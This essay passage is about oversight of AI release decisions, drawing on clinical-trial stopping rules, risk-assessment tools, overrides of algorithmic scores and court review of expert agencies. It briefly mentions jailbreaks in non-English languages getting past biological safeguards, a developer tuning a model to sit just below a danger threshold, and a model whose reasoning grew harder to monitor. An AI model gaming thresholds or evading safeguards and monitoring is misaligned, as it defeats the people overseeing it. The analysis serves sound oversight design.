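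Statisticians therefore set stopping boundaries, which demand stronger evidence than usual at each interim look. They express the evidence as a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment did nothing. These are the levels below which the p-value must fall in a trial with five looks at the data:

| Method | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
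|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks, the difference at look *k* must be at least about 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors, which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. A p-value of 0.01 would cross the Pocock boundary but not the O'Brien–Fleming one at the second look, and would cross both at the fourth.

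Crossing a boundary normally prompts a discussion about stopping. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, advise that committees should generally not treat boundaries as binding or read them in isolation. The committee's role is also usually only advisory. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration sees the committee's primary responsibility as recommending to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The organisers and the committee agree beforehand on a charter that sets out the boundaries, the meeting schedule and who receives the advice.

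### A committee that continued past its boundary

The CHARM programme tested the drug candesartan against a placebo in three linked trials with a total of 7,599 chronic heart failure patients. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) describes how the programme's monitoring committee worked. All three committee members co-wrote the paper, including Stuart Pocock, who had devised the Pocock boundary.

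The charter used a modified Haybittle–Peto boundary for deaths from any cause. The committee needed a p-value below 0.001 to recommend stopping because the drug worked, or below 0.0001 in the first 18 months. To recommend stopping because more patients were dying on candesartan, it needed a p-value below 0.01, or below 0.001 in the first 18 months. It therefore needed less evidence of harm than of benefit, much as a cautious AI panel would require less evidence to block a model than to clear it.

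| Analysis | Deaths on candesartan | Deaths on placebo | p-value | Boundary for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | 76 | 123 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| July 2000 | 133 | 198 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| March 2001 | 260 | 339 | 0.0006 | 0.001 (crossed) |
| August 2001 | 387 | 474 | 0.00103 | 0.001 |
| Final result | 886 | 945 | 0.055 | – |

In March 2001 the results crossed the boundary, but the committee unanimously recommended continuing. Its members pointed out that only one of the three trials showed a significant difference in deaths by itself. Another group of experts had yet to confirm many of the reported heart failure admissions and cardiovascular deaths, the main outcome of each trial. Patients had been in the programme for a fairly short time, and a major aim was to measure the effect over two years or more. No earlier trial had shown that candesartan prolonged the lives of such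 patients, and a small pilot had produced results suggesting it might shorten them. The members also knew that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit.

The weaker results in parts of the programme are a less convincing reason than the short follow-up. They were to be expected, because the organisers had planned to measure deaths across the whole programme, and the committee found no statistical sign that the drug worked differently in the three trials. The short follow-up matters more because doctors would prescribe the drug for years. But the committee could have foreseen that problem, and the charter could have prevented it by setting a minimum length of follow-up.

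By the end, the estimated reduction in the death rate had shrunk from 24% to 9%, and the p-value was 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Between the crossing and the final count, another 626 patients died on candesartan and 606 on placebo. This suggests that the drug's early advantage had stopped growing. It doesn't suggest that the drug had become harmful, because more of the patients taking it were still alive at the crossing. Continuing the trial still disadvantaged the placebo group. Over the whole programme, 34.5% of them died of cardiovascular causes or entered hospital with heart failure, compared with 30.2% on candesartan.

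Pocock and colleagues conclude that stopping on the statistical guideline alone would have been misleading. They were judging their own decision, and one case can't show that committees generally do better by departing from a boundary. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that did stop when it crossed its boundary, after a quarter of the planned patients had completed follow-up. The estimated benefit barely changed in the final analysis, but this only mildly supports stopping, because most of the patients in that analysis were also in the earlier one.

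The CHARM committee departed from its boundary without breaking its charter. The charter allowed it to recommend stopping for benefit only if the boundary had been crossed and there was proof beyond reasonable doubt that would be likely to influence medical practice. In July 2000, with a p-value of 0.0002, the committee could not have recommended stopping for benefit, whatever its members thought, but in March 2001 it could choose whether to do so. An AI rule could similarly forbid release until a model passes certain tests, while leaving reviewers free to refuse a model that passes them.

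### Whether every bound brings discretion back

A sceptic could object that none of these bounds really limits experts, because somebody has to interpret each one. The RESTART protocol uses a difference of three standard errors to explain "reasonable doubt", but says only that such a difference "may" be needed in a "major" outcome. A rule explaining those words would contain other words that need interpretation, and so would any rule explaining them.

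The objection does show that rules can't eliminate discretion. Remington made a similar point about the Model Penal Code, an ambitious attempt to improve American criminal law. He thought it could only slightly reduce the need for officials to use discretion.

Bounds on expert discretion can differ in tightness. If 100 statisticians examined the CHARM results of July 2000, practically all of them would agree that 0.0002 is not below 0.0001. They would probably disagree about whether the results of March 2001 amounted to proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator could measure how tight a bound is by giving the same evidence to several independent panels and counting how often they reach the same answer. Panels that agree would be applying the same rule, even if their answer were wrong.

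A precise bound still leaves discretion to whoever chooses the number, and that choice can decide the outcome. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and found that the trial would have continued past the second interim analysis under an O'Brien–Fleming design but stopped there under a Pocock design because success looked unlikely. People who choose a boundary before the trial don't know whom it will favour, whereas reviewers who settle on a standard after seeing a model's test scores can pick one that the model passes.

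Tighter bounds are not always better. Davis wanted legislatures to answer the major questions of criminal law clearly and precisely. Remington replied that legislatures had deliberately kept gambling laws broad so that commercial gamblers couldn't find loopholes. A developer could likewise train a model to score just below a published danger level without making it any safer. The developer would gain much less from knowing exactly who will decide, by what date, and who has to prove what, so a regulator can make those rules precise even if it leaves the standard of acceptable risk fairly loose.

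## How a qualitative judgement can be explained

Even tight rules leave reviewers something to judge, such as whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. Outsiders can dispute that judgement only if they know how the reviewers reached it.

### What an adequate explanation contains

An explanation starts with the evidence, described in enough detail for another expert to ask for it or repeat the test. Evidence about an AI model often supports conflicting conclusions, so the reviewers also need to state how much weight they gave each piece and why. They should name the other decisions they could have made and explain why they rejected them. If a reviewer disagreed, the record should include the dissent in wording that the dissenter accepts.

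The reviewers should express their uncertainty as a probability or a range where they can, because readers interpret words like "unlikely" very differently. They should also state what would have changed their decision, so that later evidence can prove them wrong.

Suppose a panel has to decide whether a model has crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk. A bad explanation might read like this:

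> Our internal and external experts extensively evaluated the model's biological capabilities. The model improved on earlier versions in some areas, but considering all the evidence, we are confident that it does not give novices meaningful assistance. It therefore remains below the threshold.

A good one might read like this:

> We find that the model has not crossed the threshold. We gave most weight to a two-week trial in which 80 novices planned a harmless laboratory procedure that demands similar skills. Six of the 40 who used the model produced a workable plan, compared with four of the 40 who had only a search engine. The model scored 81% on a written test, higher than our own biologists, but we gave this little weight because novices in the trial seldom managed to turn such knowledge into a plan. The trial was small, and its results are compatible with a true improvement of 19 percentage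 points. We considered treating the threshold as crossed until we had run a larger trial, but decided against it because the hardest step in all six successful plans came from published sources that the search group also found. One of our five members disagreed, arguing that a determined attacker would spend far longer than two weeks. Our estimates of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold range from 5% to 40%, with a median of 15%. We would have found that the model had crossed the threshold if ten people in the model group had succeeded.

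The first paragraph would fit almost any evaluation of any model. The second is specific enough for a critic to show that the panel is wrong, if it is wrong. She could argue that the panel has not shown the model to be safe, because it can't exclude an improvement of 19 points, or ask why ten successes would have mattered when six did not.

Developers already publish long accounts of their judgements, including Anthropic's Risk Reports, but length alone doesn't explain a judgement. A list of 40 test results without weights would explain less than the paragraph above. Some details of biological tests are too dangerous to publish, but a panel can give those to reviewers in confidence and still publish its weights, dissent and estimates.

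### Structured professional judgement

Psychiatrists and psychologists often have to judge whether a patient or prisoner will become violent. They traditionally used unstructured judgement, a clinical opinion in no set form. It is quick and flexible, but *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that its structure can differ between clinicians, and even between patients of the same clinician. Actuarial tools instead calculate risk by fixed rules, much as insurers do.

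Structured professional judgement lies between them. With the HCR-20, a widely used tool that lists 20 risk factors, the assessor first gathers records and interviews the person. She rates whether each factor, such as past violence or poor insight, is present and how much it matters in this case. She then explains in writing why the person has been violent, describes what future violence might look like, and plans how to prevent it. She gives an overall rating last. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that such tools produce categories such as low, medium or high, which readers should not treat as probabilities.

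No formula turns the 20 factors into the rating, so one factor can outweigh ten others. But anyone who disagrees with the rating can find the factor on which they and the assessor differ. The main drawback is the time the assessment takes. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* mentions this, though it also cites a survey in which 90% of Britain's medium secure psychiatric units reported using such tools. A panel assessing an AI model could work through a similar list, covering test results, the ease of bypassing safeguards, who will have access and how people misused earlier models.

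### Formal expert elicitation

Formal elicitation is a way to get comparable estimates from several experts when data are scarce. The organisers start with a question that an observation could in principle answer, such as how many of 100 novices would complete a task within a month. They give every expert the same evidence, and each expert privately writes down low, best and high estimates.

Methods differ in what happens next. In the IDEA protocol, the experts see one another's estimates, discuss why they differ and privately revise their own. The organisers then combine the results. Cooke's method adds test questions whose answers the organisers know, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow but still usually contained the truth. In SHELF, a facilitator helps the group agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

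*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests these three methods for AI and describes the goal as a single probability distribution. A combined figure is convenient for calculation but can make an explanation worse. If one expert's estimate is 5% and another's is 40%, the average of 22.5% represents neither view. The organisers should therefore keep the individual estimates and the reasons behind them.

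### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument from evidence to a claim that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Its author starts with the main claim, for example that offering a model through a website will not help novices make a biological weapon. The author then divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, such as that ordinary users can't get past the safeguards, that staff will quickly detect anyone who does, and that thieves can't steal the model. Under each claim the author sets out the evidence, why it supports the claim and what it assumes. Critics look for ways each step could fail, and the author answers them or revises the argument. A good case also includes an expiry condition, such as someone finding a new way around the safeguards.

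This layout makes a missing step easier to notice, but the author still chooses the claims. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry later found that the people responsible for it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. People who are already sure that a system is safe can treat the method as paperwork instead of using it to find out whether they are right.

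### Modelling cyber risk with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues find other faults in developers' thresholds for cyberattacks besides undefined words like "meaningful". Many thresholds don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Most compare a new model with existing AI rather than with what people could do without AI, so each small increase in danger can look acceptable. A few developers have used numbers. The threshold set by the AI company Magic includes a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks but later removed that figure.

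As an alternative, Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. Its builders divide a threshold into variables and draw an arrow wherever one influences another. They estimate how likely each variable is to take each value, given the variables that influence it. The estimates can come from model tests, records of attacks or expert elicitation. When new evidence arrives, software recalculates every probability it affects.

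A small network with invented numbers illustrates the calculation. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model can write expert-level phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. They put the probability that the model causes intolerable harm at 60% if it has this ability and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of intolerable harm is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. The model then passes a test that 80% of models with the ability pass and 20% of models without it pass. The probability that it has the ability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%, and the probability of intolerable harm rises to 42%.

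A sceptic who thinks 60% is too high can replace it with 30%, which lowers the answer to 23%. The dispute is then about one number rather than the word "meaningful". Varying the inputs this way, called sensitivity analysis, also shows which of them most need better evidence.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing to illustrate how research findings could become variables in a network. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated system, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. They acknowledge that no objective data exist for checking a network's estimates of intolerable risk, but they suggest partial checks, such as whether the network would have predicted attacks that later took place. Someone must also keep the network up to date. Until better data exist, a figure like 42% is more useful for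 finding where people disagree than for deciding whether to release a model.

### A public taxonomy of evaluation choices

Developers also make choices that readers can mistake for technical ones. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's published account of its tests on GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task meant to measure its abilities, and OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice risks overestimating the model's abilities in order to avoid underestimating them. It is a sensible precaution, but it is also a decision about which mistake is worse, and OpenAI does not identify it as one in its account.

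Another of Martino Lena's examples is harder to defend as mere caution. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. Better tests could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but they couldn't determine how much deterioration is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, publish a taxonomy of the points where developers have to make such choices. Developers would have to place each decision in the taxonomy and give the principle behind it, but could still decide as they liked. The Office could then compare companies and ask why one consistently chose differently from the rest.

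This would correct a weakness, because the developer now largely decides which of its choices need explaining. A company could still give the same stock reason every time, but the repetition would be easy to spot. The Office would also have to update the taxonomy as developers change how they build and test models.

### Whether structure makes judgements more accurate

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with fixed formulas for predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%.

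Greater accuracy does not always mean better decisions, because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and diagnostic formulas largely to how readily each diagnoses a disease.

Structure also helps when experts keep the final decision. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) analysed 31 studies with 45,673 judgements about future offending. Structured tools predicted better than unstructured judgement, even after allowing for weaknesses in the studies. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal* describes an earlier analysis that found no significant difference in accuracy between actuarial tools and structured professional judgement. A panel may therefore gain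 from structure without adopting a formula. Even so, only 41% of the people such tools rated as high risk went on to commit a violent offence.

### What happens when professionals override a score

Many professionals receive a score and may override it, meaning that they depart from what it indicates. US federal probation officers, for example, use a score to decide how closely to supervise offenders. They must justify a discretionary override in writing, and a supervisor must approve it. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, studied 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of the scores, nearly always to raise the risk level. The table gives the share of offenders whom police arrested again within a year:

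| Original risk level | Officer kept the level | Officer raised it to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

The people whom officers moved to "high" did not reoffend more often than others with the same score, as they should have if the officers had spotted dangers that the score left out. Closer supervision may have prevented some offences, since low-risk offenders whom officers moved to "high" had about three times as many monthly contacts as other low-risk offenders. But supervision is very unlikely to have cancelled out the extra risk so exactly in all three groups. A better defence of the overrides is that about half of them followed a policy on sex offenders, for whom the severity of a possible crime may matter more than the chance of any arrest.

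*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) studied 40,539 people assessed with a tool from Ontario and also found that overrides generally made predictions worse. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies and measures accuracy by the chance that a tool ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, which would be 50% for a coin toss. For people whose ratings assessors had overridden, this fell from 67% before the override to 59% after it.

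*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each bail judge in a large US city with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Defendants released by the judges missed court or faced a new arrest 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random.

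The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the information in the score much as their colleagues did, but made better use of facts the score left out, such as mental health and addiction. However, *Man and machine* (2026) puts the sample at 62 judges, so this group had only about six members.

### The Allegheny County screeners

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20 for these reports. If the part of the score that predicted a child's removal from home reached 18, there was a rebuttable presumption that staff would investigate, and they needed a supervisor's approval not to.

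The county later found that a software fault had made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigations of those underestimated cases also led to services for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for the others.

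The staff could still see the county's records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and most errors were small. They may have been correcting faulty data rather than predicting better than a working algorithm would have. They still investigated most of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory.

A randomised trial offers stronger evidence that experts and a score can work well together. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child-protection workers a risk score for some families but not others, across 4,681 cases, and the workers could ignore it. Children in the score group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers investigated no more families overall. Notes of the teams' discussions suggest that having the score let them think about what it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon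 and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly.

Human oversight does not always work this way. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to correct an algorithm's least accurate recommendations. A recommendation can also make one choice easier to defend. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A reviewer who reads that a model is "below threshold" may likewise find a lenient decision easier to defend.

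The contrast between these cases suggests that experts add the most when they know something relevant that the score leaves out. Many probation officers instead cited drug problems or criminal history, which their score had already counted. An AI oversight panel that overrides a test result should therefore have to name the information the test lacked.

### Which findings apply to rare catastrophes

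These studies measured accuracy against thousands of arrests, diagnoses and hospital admissions. Nobody has comparable data on pandemics caused with the help of AI, so people writing a formula to predict one would have to guess the weights. Grove and colleagues' result therefore gives little reason to expect such a formula to predict better than experts can.

Warnings are also harder to interpret when dangerous models are rare. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in tools that predict reoffending. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, about 32% of the flagged models are dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, that share falls below 1%. Reviewers who couldn't recognise a dangerous model could then clear almost every flagged model for years and still seem to be right.

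The findings on overrides apply only partly to AI oversight. Probation officers almost always raised the risk level, while the override that matters most for AI safety is clearing a model despite a worrying result. The bail study is more relevant because its judges departed from 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Their poor record is a reason to require more evidence for clearing a model than for holding it back.

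Two other lessons don't depend on counting catastrophes. Written reasons and a supervisor's signature did not make the probation officers' overrides accurate, so there is no reason to assume they would make an AI panel's judgements accurate. The Allegheny staff could notice faulty scores because they could see the underlying records. Reviewers of AI models likewise need a test's transcripts and raw results as well as its final score.

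### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People may decide first and find their reasons afterwards. A panel might approve a model because the company has announced a release date, then write a careful explanation that cites test results. The probation study gives some grounds to suspect this. Officers sometimes cited electronic monitoring or unpaid fines to justify an override, which suggests that they were responding to their workload rather than to a greater risk of crime.

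Stated reasons can still be informative. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the bail judges, the factors the judges called important were broadly consistent with their decisions. The less accurate judges said they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race. A rationalisation can also contain a sound argument, and critics don't need to know anyone's motives to check whether the evidence supports a conclusion. An influence that the explanation leaves out is harder to check.

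One safeguard is for each reviewer to write down, before a test, what result would put the model over the threshold, what result they expect and how confident they are. Someone outside the team would keep a dated copy. If the panel in the invented example had set its limit at six successes and then raised it to ten after six novices succeeded, the dated copy would show the change. The panel might have a good reason for it, but would have to state that reason openly. Courts have a related rule that limits officials' use of reasons supplied after a decision.

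Predictions also allow a limited check on reviewers' accuracy. Reviewers can't test their estimates of catastrophic risk, but they can predict how long outside testers will take to break a safeguard, or how a model will score on its next evaluation. A reviewer who is often wrong about those deserves less trust about catastrophic risk. Being right is weaker evidence, because someone who forecasts test scores well may still misjudge terrorists. Setting criteria early also doesn't stop a developer from choosing lenient ones, especially if it has already tried the tests on an unfinished version of the model.

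Independent panels can measure how tight a bound is and how far a judgement depends on who makes it. Suppose two panels judge the same 20 past or invented cases without consulting each other, and each finds that the model stayed below the threshold in 16 of them. If they agree on 16 of the 20 cases, their agreement rate is 80%, but two panels that gave answers at random in the same proportions would agree 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is therefore only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

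The same method can test for a hidden influence. The organisers could tell a random half of the panels that a competitor will release a similar model next week. If those panels approve more models than the others on the same evidence, the news has affected them, even if none of their explanations mention it. Angelova and colleagues found a similar effect outside the laboratory, where the less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

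Panels with the same training may miss the same things, so organisers should choose panels with different backgrounds. If the panels disagree, the developer should not present either conclusion as the experts' view.

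## How and by whom the judgement can be reviewed

An independent panel's finding that the experts were wrong has no effect unless somebody can correct the decision. A reviewer therefore needs the power to correct mistakes, as well as access to the evidence and a standard of review, which sets how wrong a decision must be before the reviewer may overturn it.

### What different reviewers can do

Few reviewers have everything they need. The table describes typical arrangements for a decision to release an AI model:

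| Reviewer | Access | Standard | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Anything it asks for | Whatever it chooses | Can reverse the decision |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to share | Its own expert judgement | Can advise, and sometimes publish |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The test in the law | Can restrict or fine, if the law allows |
| A court | Mainly the decision-maker's own file | Usually lenient on technical matters | Can annul a regulator's decision |
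| The public | Published documents | None | Can only apply pressure |

The board has the best access and the most power, but it shares the company's interest in releasing the model. Outside evaluators, such as Anthropic's external reviewers, may understand the tests as well as the developer does but can rarely stop a release. Judges understand the tests much less, but they have no stake in the release. Reviewers can therefore achieve more together. For example, an evaluator who finds a faulty test could report it to a regulator, which could order the developer to redo it.

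Reviewers' power to correct a decision also depends on when they review it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, reviewers cannot retrieve the copies that others have downloaded.

### One release decision under four standards

Suppose a panel has to decide whether a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are adequate. The rules require it to consult the security team and give written reasons. Testers try to get past the safeguards 1,000 times. All 900 attempts in English fail, but four of the 100 attempts in other languages succeed. The panel consults the security team and approves the release. In its written reasons, it reports that the safeguards stopped 99.6% of attempts but doesn't mention the other languages.

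| Standard | The reviewer's question | Result | Another fault that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | Would I release this model? | She refuses, because she considers a 4% success rate too high | Any disagreement with the panel |
| Close scrutiny of the reasoning | Did the panel consider the important evidence, and does it support the conclusion? | She sends the decision back, because attackers can choose whichever language works | Ignoring an obvious alternative, such as a limited release |
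| Manifest error | Is this so plainly wrong that no competent panel could have decided it? | She lets it stand, because competent experts might disagree about four successes | Testing the wrong version of the model |
| Procedure only | Did the panel follow the required steps? | She lets it stand | Forgetting to consult the security team |

The strictest standard is for the reviewer to decide the case afresh, but this improves decisions only if the reviewer's judgement is at least as good as the panel's. Under close scrutiny, the panel keeps the final choice, and it could approve the release again after blocking the other languages or showing that the four answers were useless. A reviewer who checks only procedure could overturn the approval of a harmless model because of a missed consultation, yet uphold a disastrous approval because the panel followed the procedure.

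A strict standard does little good unless the reviewer can see the underlying evidence. A reviewer who received only the panel's written reasons would see the figure of 99.6% and have no reason to ask about languages. She would need the results of the individual attempts to notice the problem.

Reviewers can also apply different standards to different parts of the same decision. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* explains that US courts decide for themselves what a statute means but review an agency's use of discretion more leniently. A court might therefore decide for itself whether a modified model counts as a new "model" under a statute, but largely defer to the regulator on whether the model is dangerous.

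### How American courts review experts

American courts apply the following rules to government agencies, which would include an AI regulator but not a private company's safety panel. A company could adopt similar rules.

*SEC v. Chenery* concerned managers of a utility company who bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. Under one plan, their purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC required them to give up the stock at cost plus dividends, relying on what it took to be established court rulings about directors' duties. The US Supreme Court held in 1943 that those rulings didn't support the order. It refused to uphold the order on any other ground, because a court must judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave.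 The agency must also state those reasons clearly enough that judges don't have to guess what they were.

The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on the statute and on its own experience with reorganisations. In 1947 the Court upheld the new order. The rule stops an agency's lawyers from defending a decision with reasons the agency did not give, but the agency can still decide again for new reasons. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts are stricter with agencies on this point than with Congress or lower courts, whose decisions they may uphold on grounds other than those given.

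Under a similar rule, an AI regulator that approved a model because of one test could not defend the approval in court with a different test after critics had discredited the first. It would have to make a new decision and record its new reasons.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) is the best-known example of close scrutiny. The US road safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, but it dropped the requirement in 1981 before carmakers had to comply. Most carmakers had planned to install automatic belts that drivers could detach, and the agency doubted that these would improve safety much. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained its change of mind. According to Pierce (2026), the agency had failed to consider an alternative to dropping the rule and had relied on a factual finding that the evidence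 contradicted.

All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered the alternative of simply requiring airbags, but they split five to four over its reasoning about seat belts. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four, argued that a newly elected administration could reasonably weigh the costs and benefits differently. Judges may find it easier to agree that experts ignored an option than that they misread the evidence.

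According to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), *State Farm* requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts to its decision. The ruling did not order the agency to restore the requirement it had dropped, but the Justice Department later recorded that the government had adopted a new standard requiring carmakers to phase in airbags or other automatic protection from September 1986. If no court had reviewed the agency's reasons, its decision to drop the requirement would probably have stood.

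Eighteen days before it decided *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court had been much more lenient with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, it unanimously upheld the Commission's assumption that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing into the environment. No permanent store existed, but the Court noted that the Commission's staff believed engineers would develop the technology. It held that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) likewise describes judicial deference as arguably at its peak on scientific questions.

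The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the nuclear regulator had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why it did not change the overall assessment, while the road safety agency had never discussed requiring airbags. But if judges treat every prediction about a new technology as frontier science, they could give almost every judgement about advanced AI their lightest review.

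*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) moved further towards deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The study mentioned that the railway could increase drilling and refining but didn't examine those effects in detail. An appeals court annulled the approval, and the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none. The majority said judges should not micromanage an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a study if the final decision is "reasonable and reasonably explained".

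Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads the ruling narrowly. On its reading, the board had no power to reject the railway over the oil it would carry, so a longer study of drilling could not have affected the decision. This suggests that limits on a reviewer's powers also affect which evidence she must examine. An AI panel with authority only over biological risk could similarly defend leaving cyberattacks out of its analysis.

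Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, is more worried about deference. He argues that Congress passed the environmental law partly because it distrusted agencies whose main job was to promote development, and that broad deference protects those same agencies. He also notes the majority's view that a court need not annul an approval just because the study behind it is defective. Both points matter for AI. Deference is easier to justify when experts have no interest in the result, but a developer's own panel clearly has one.

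### How the EU's highest court reviews experts

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has also had to review technical judgements that it could not easily make itself. In one of its leading cases, *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a Munich university had imported an electron microscope from Japan. Universities paid no customs duty on imported scientific instruments unless a European company made an equivalent. The European Commission decided in 1983 that a Philips microscope was equivalent, so the university owed almost 35,000 Deutschmarks.

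Until then, the CJEU had overturned such decisions only for a manifest error or a misuse of power. The German court that referred the case doubted whether such limited review was enough. The CJEU accepted that the Commission needed discretion in technical matters, but held that this discretion made procedural safeguards more important. The Commission had to examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, let the university put its case and give adequate reasons.

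The Commission had done none of this properly. It admitted that it always followed the opinion of a group of experts because it had no other information. Nothing showed that these experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, such as chemistry and biology, or had consulted anyone who did. The university, which knew best what the instrument had to do, had no chance to address the experts. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The court annulled the decision without deciding which microscope was better.

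An AI panel could fail in the same ways. A group of software engineers would be poorly qualified to judge whether a model helps people grow a virus, and a paragraph copied from the last model's report would not explain why the new model is safe. Courts can also be slow. In this case, eight years passed between the Commission's decision and the ruling, far longer than most AI models stay in use.

The CJEU examined the evidence more closely in *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005). The Commission had prohibited a merger between the owner of Tetra Pak, which dominated the market for certain drinks cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for those machines by 2005. A lower EU court annulled the prohibition in 2002, and the CJEU upheld that ruling.

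The CJEU accepted that the Commission had some discretion over economic questions. But judges must check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the conclusion. The court considered this check especially necessary for predictions, because the chains of cause and effect in such a merger are uncertain and hard to establish. In *Baltimore Gas*, the American court had treated the difficulty of prediction as a reason for more deference.

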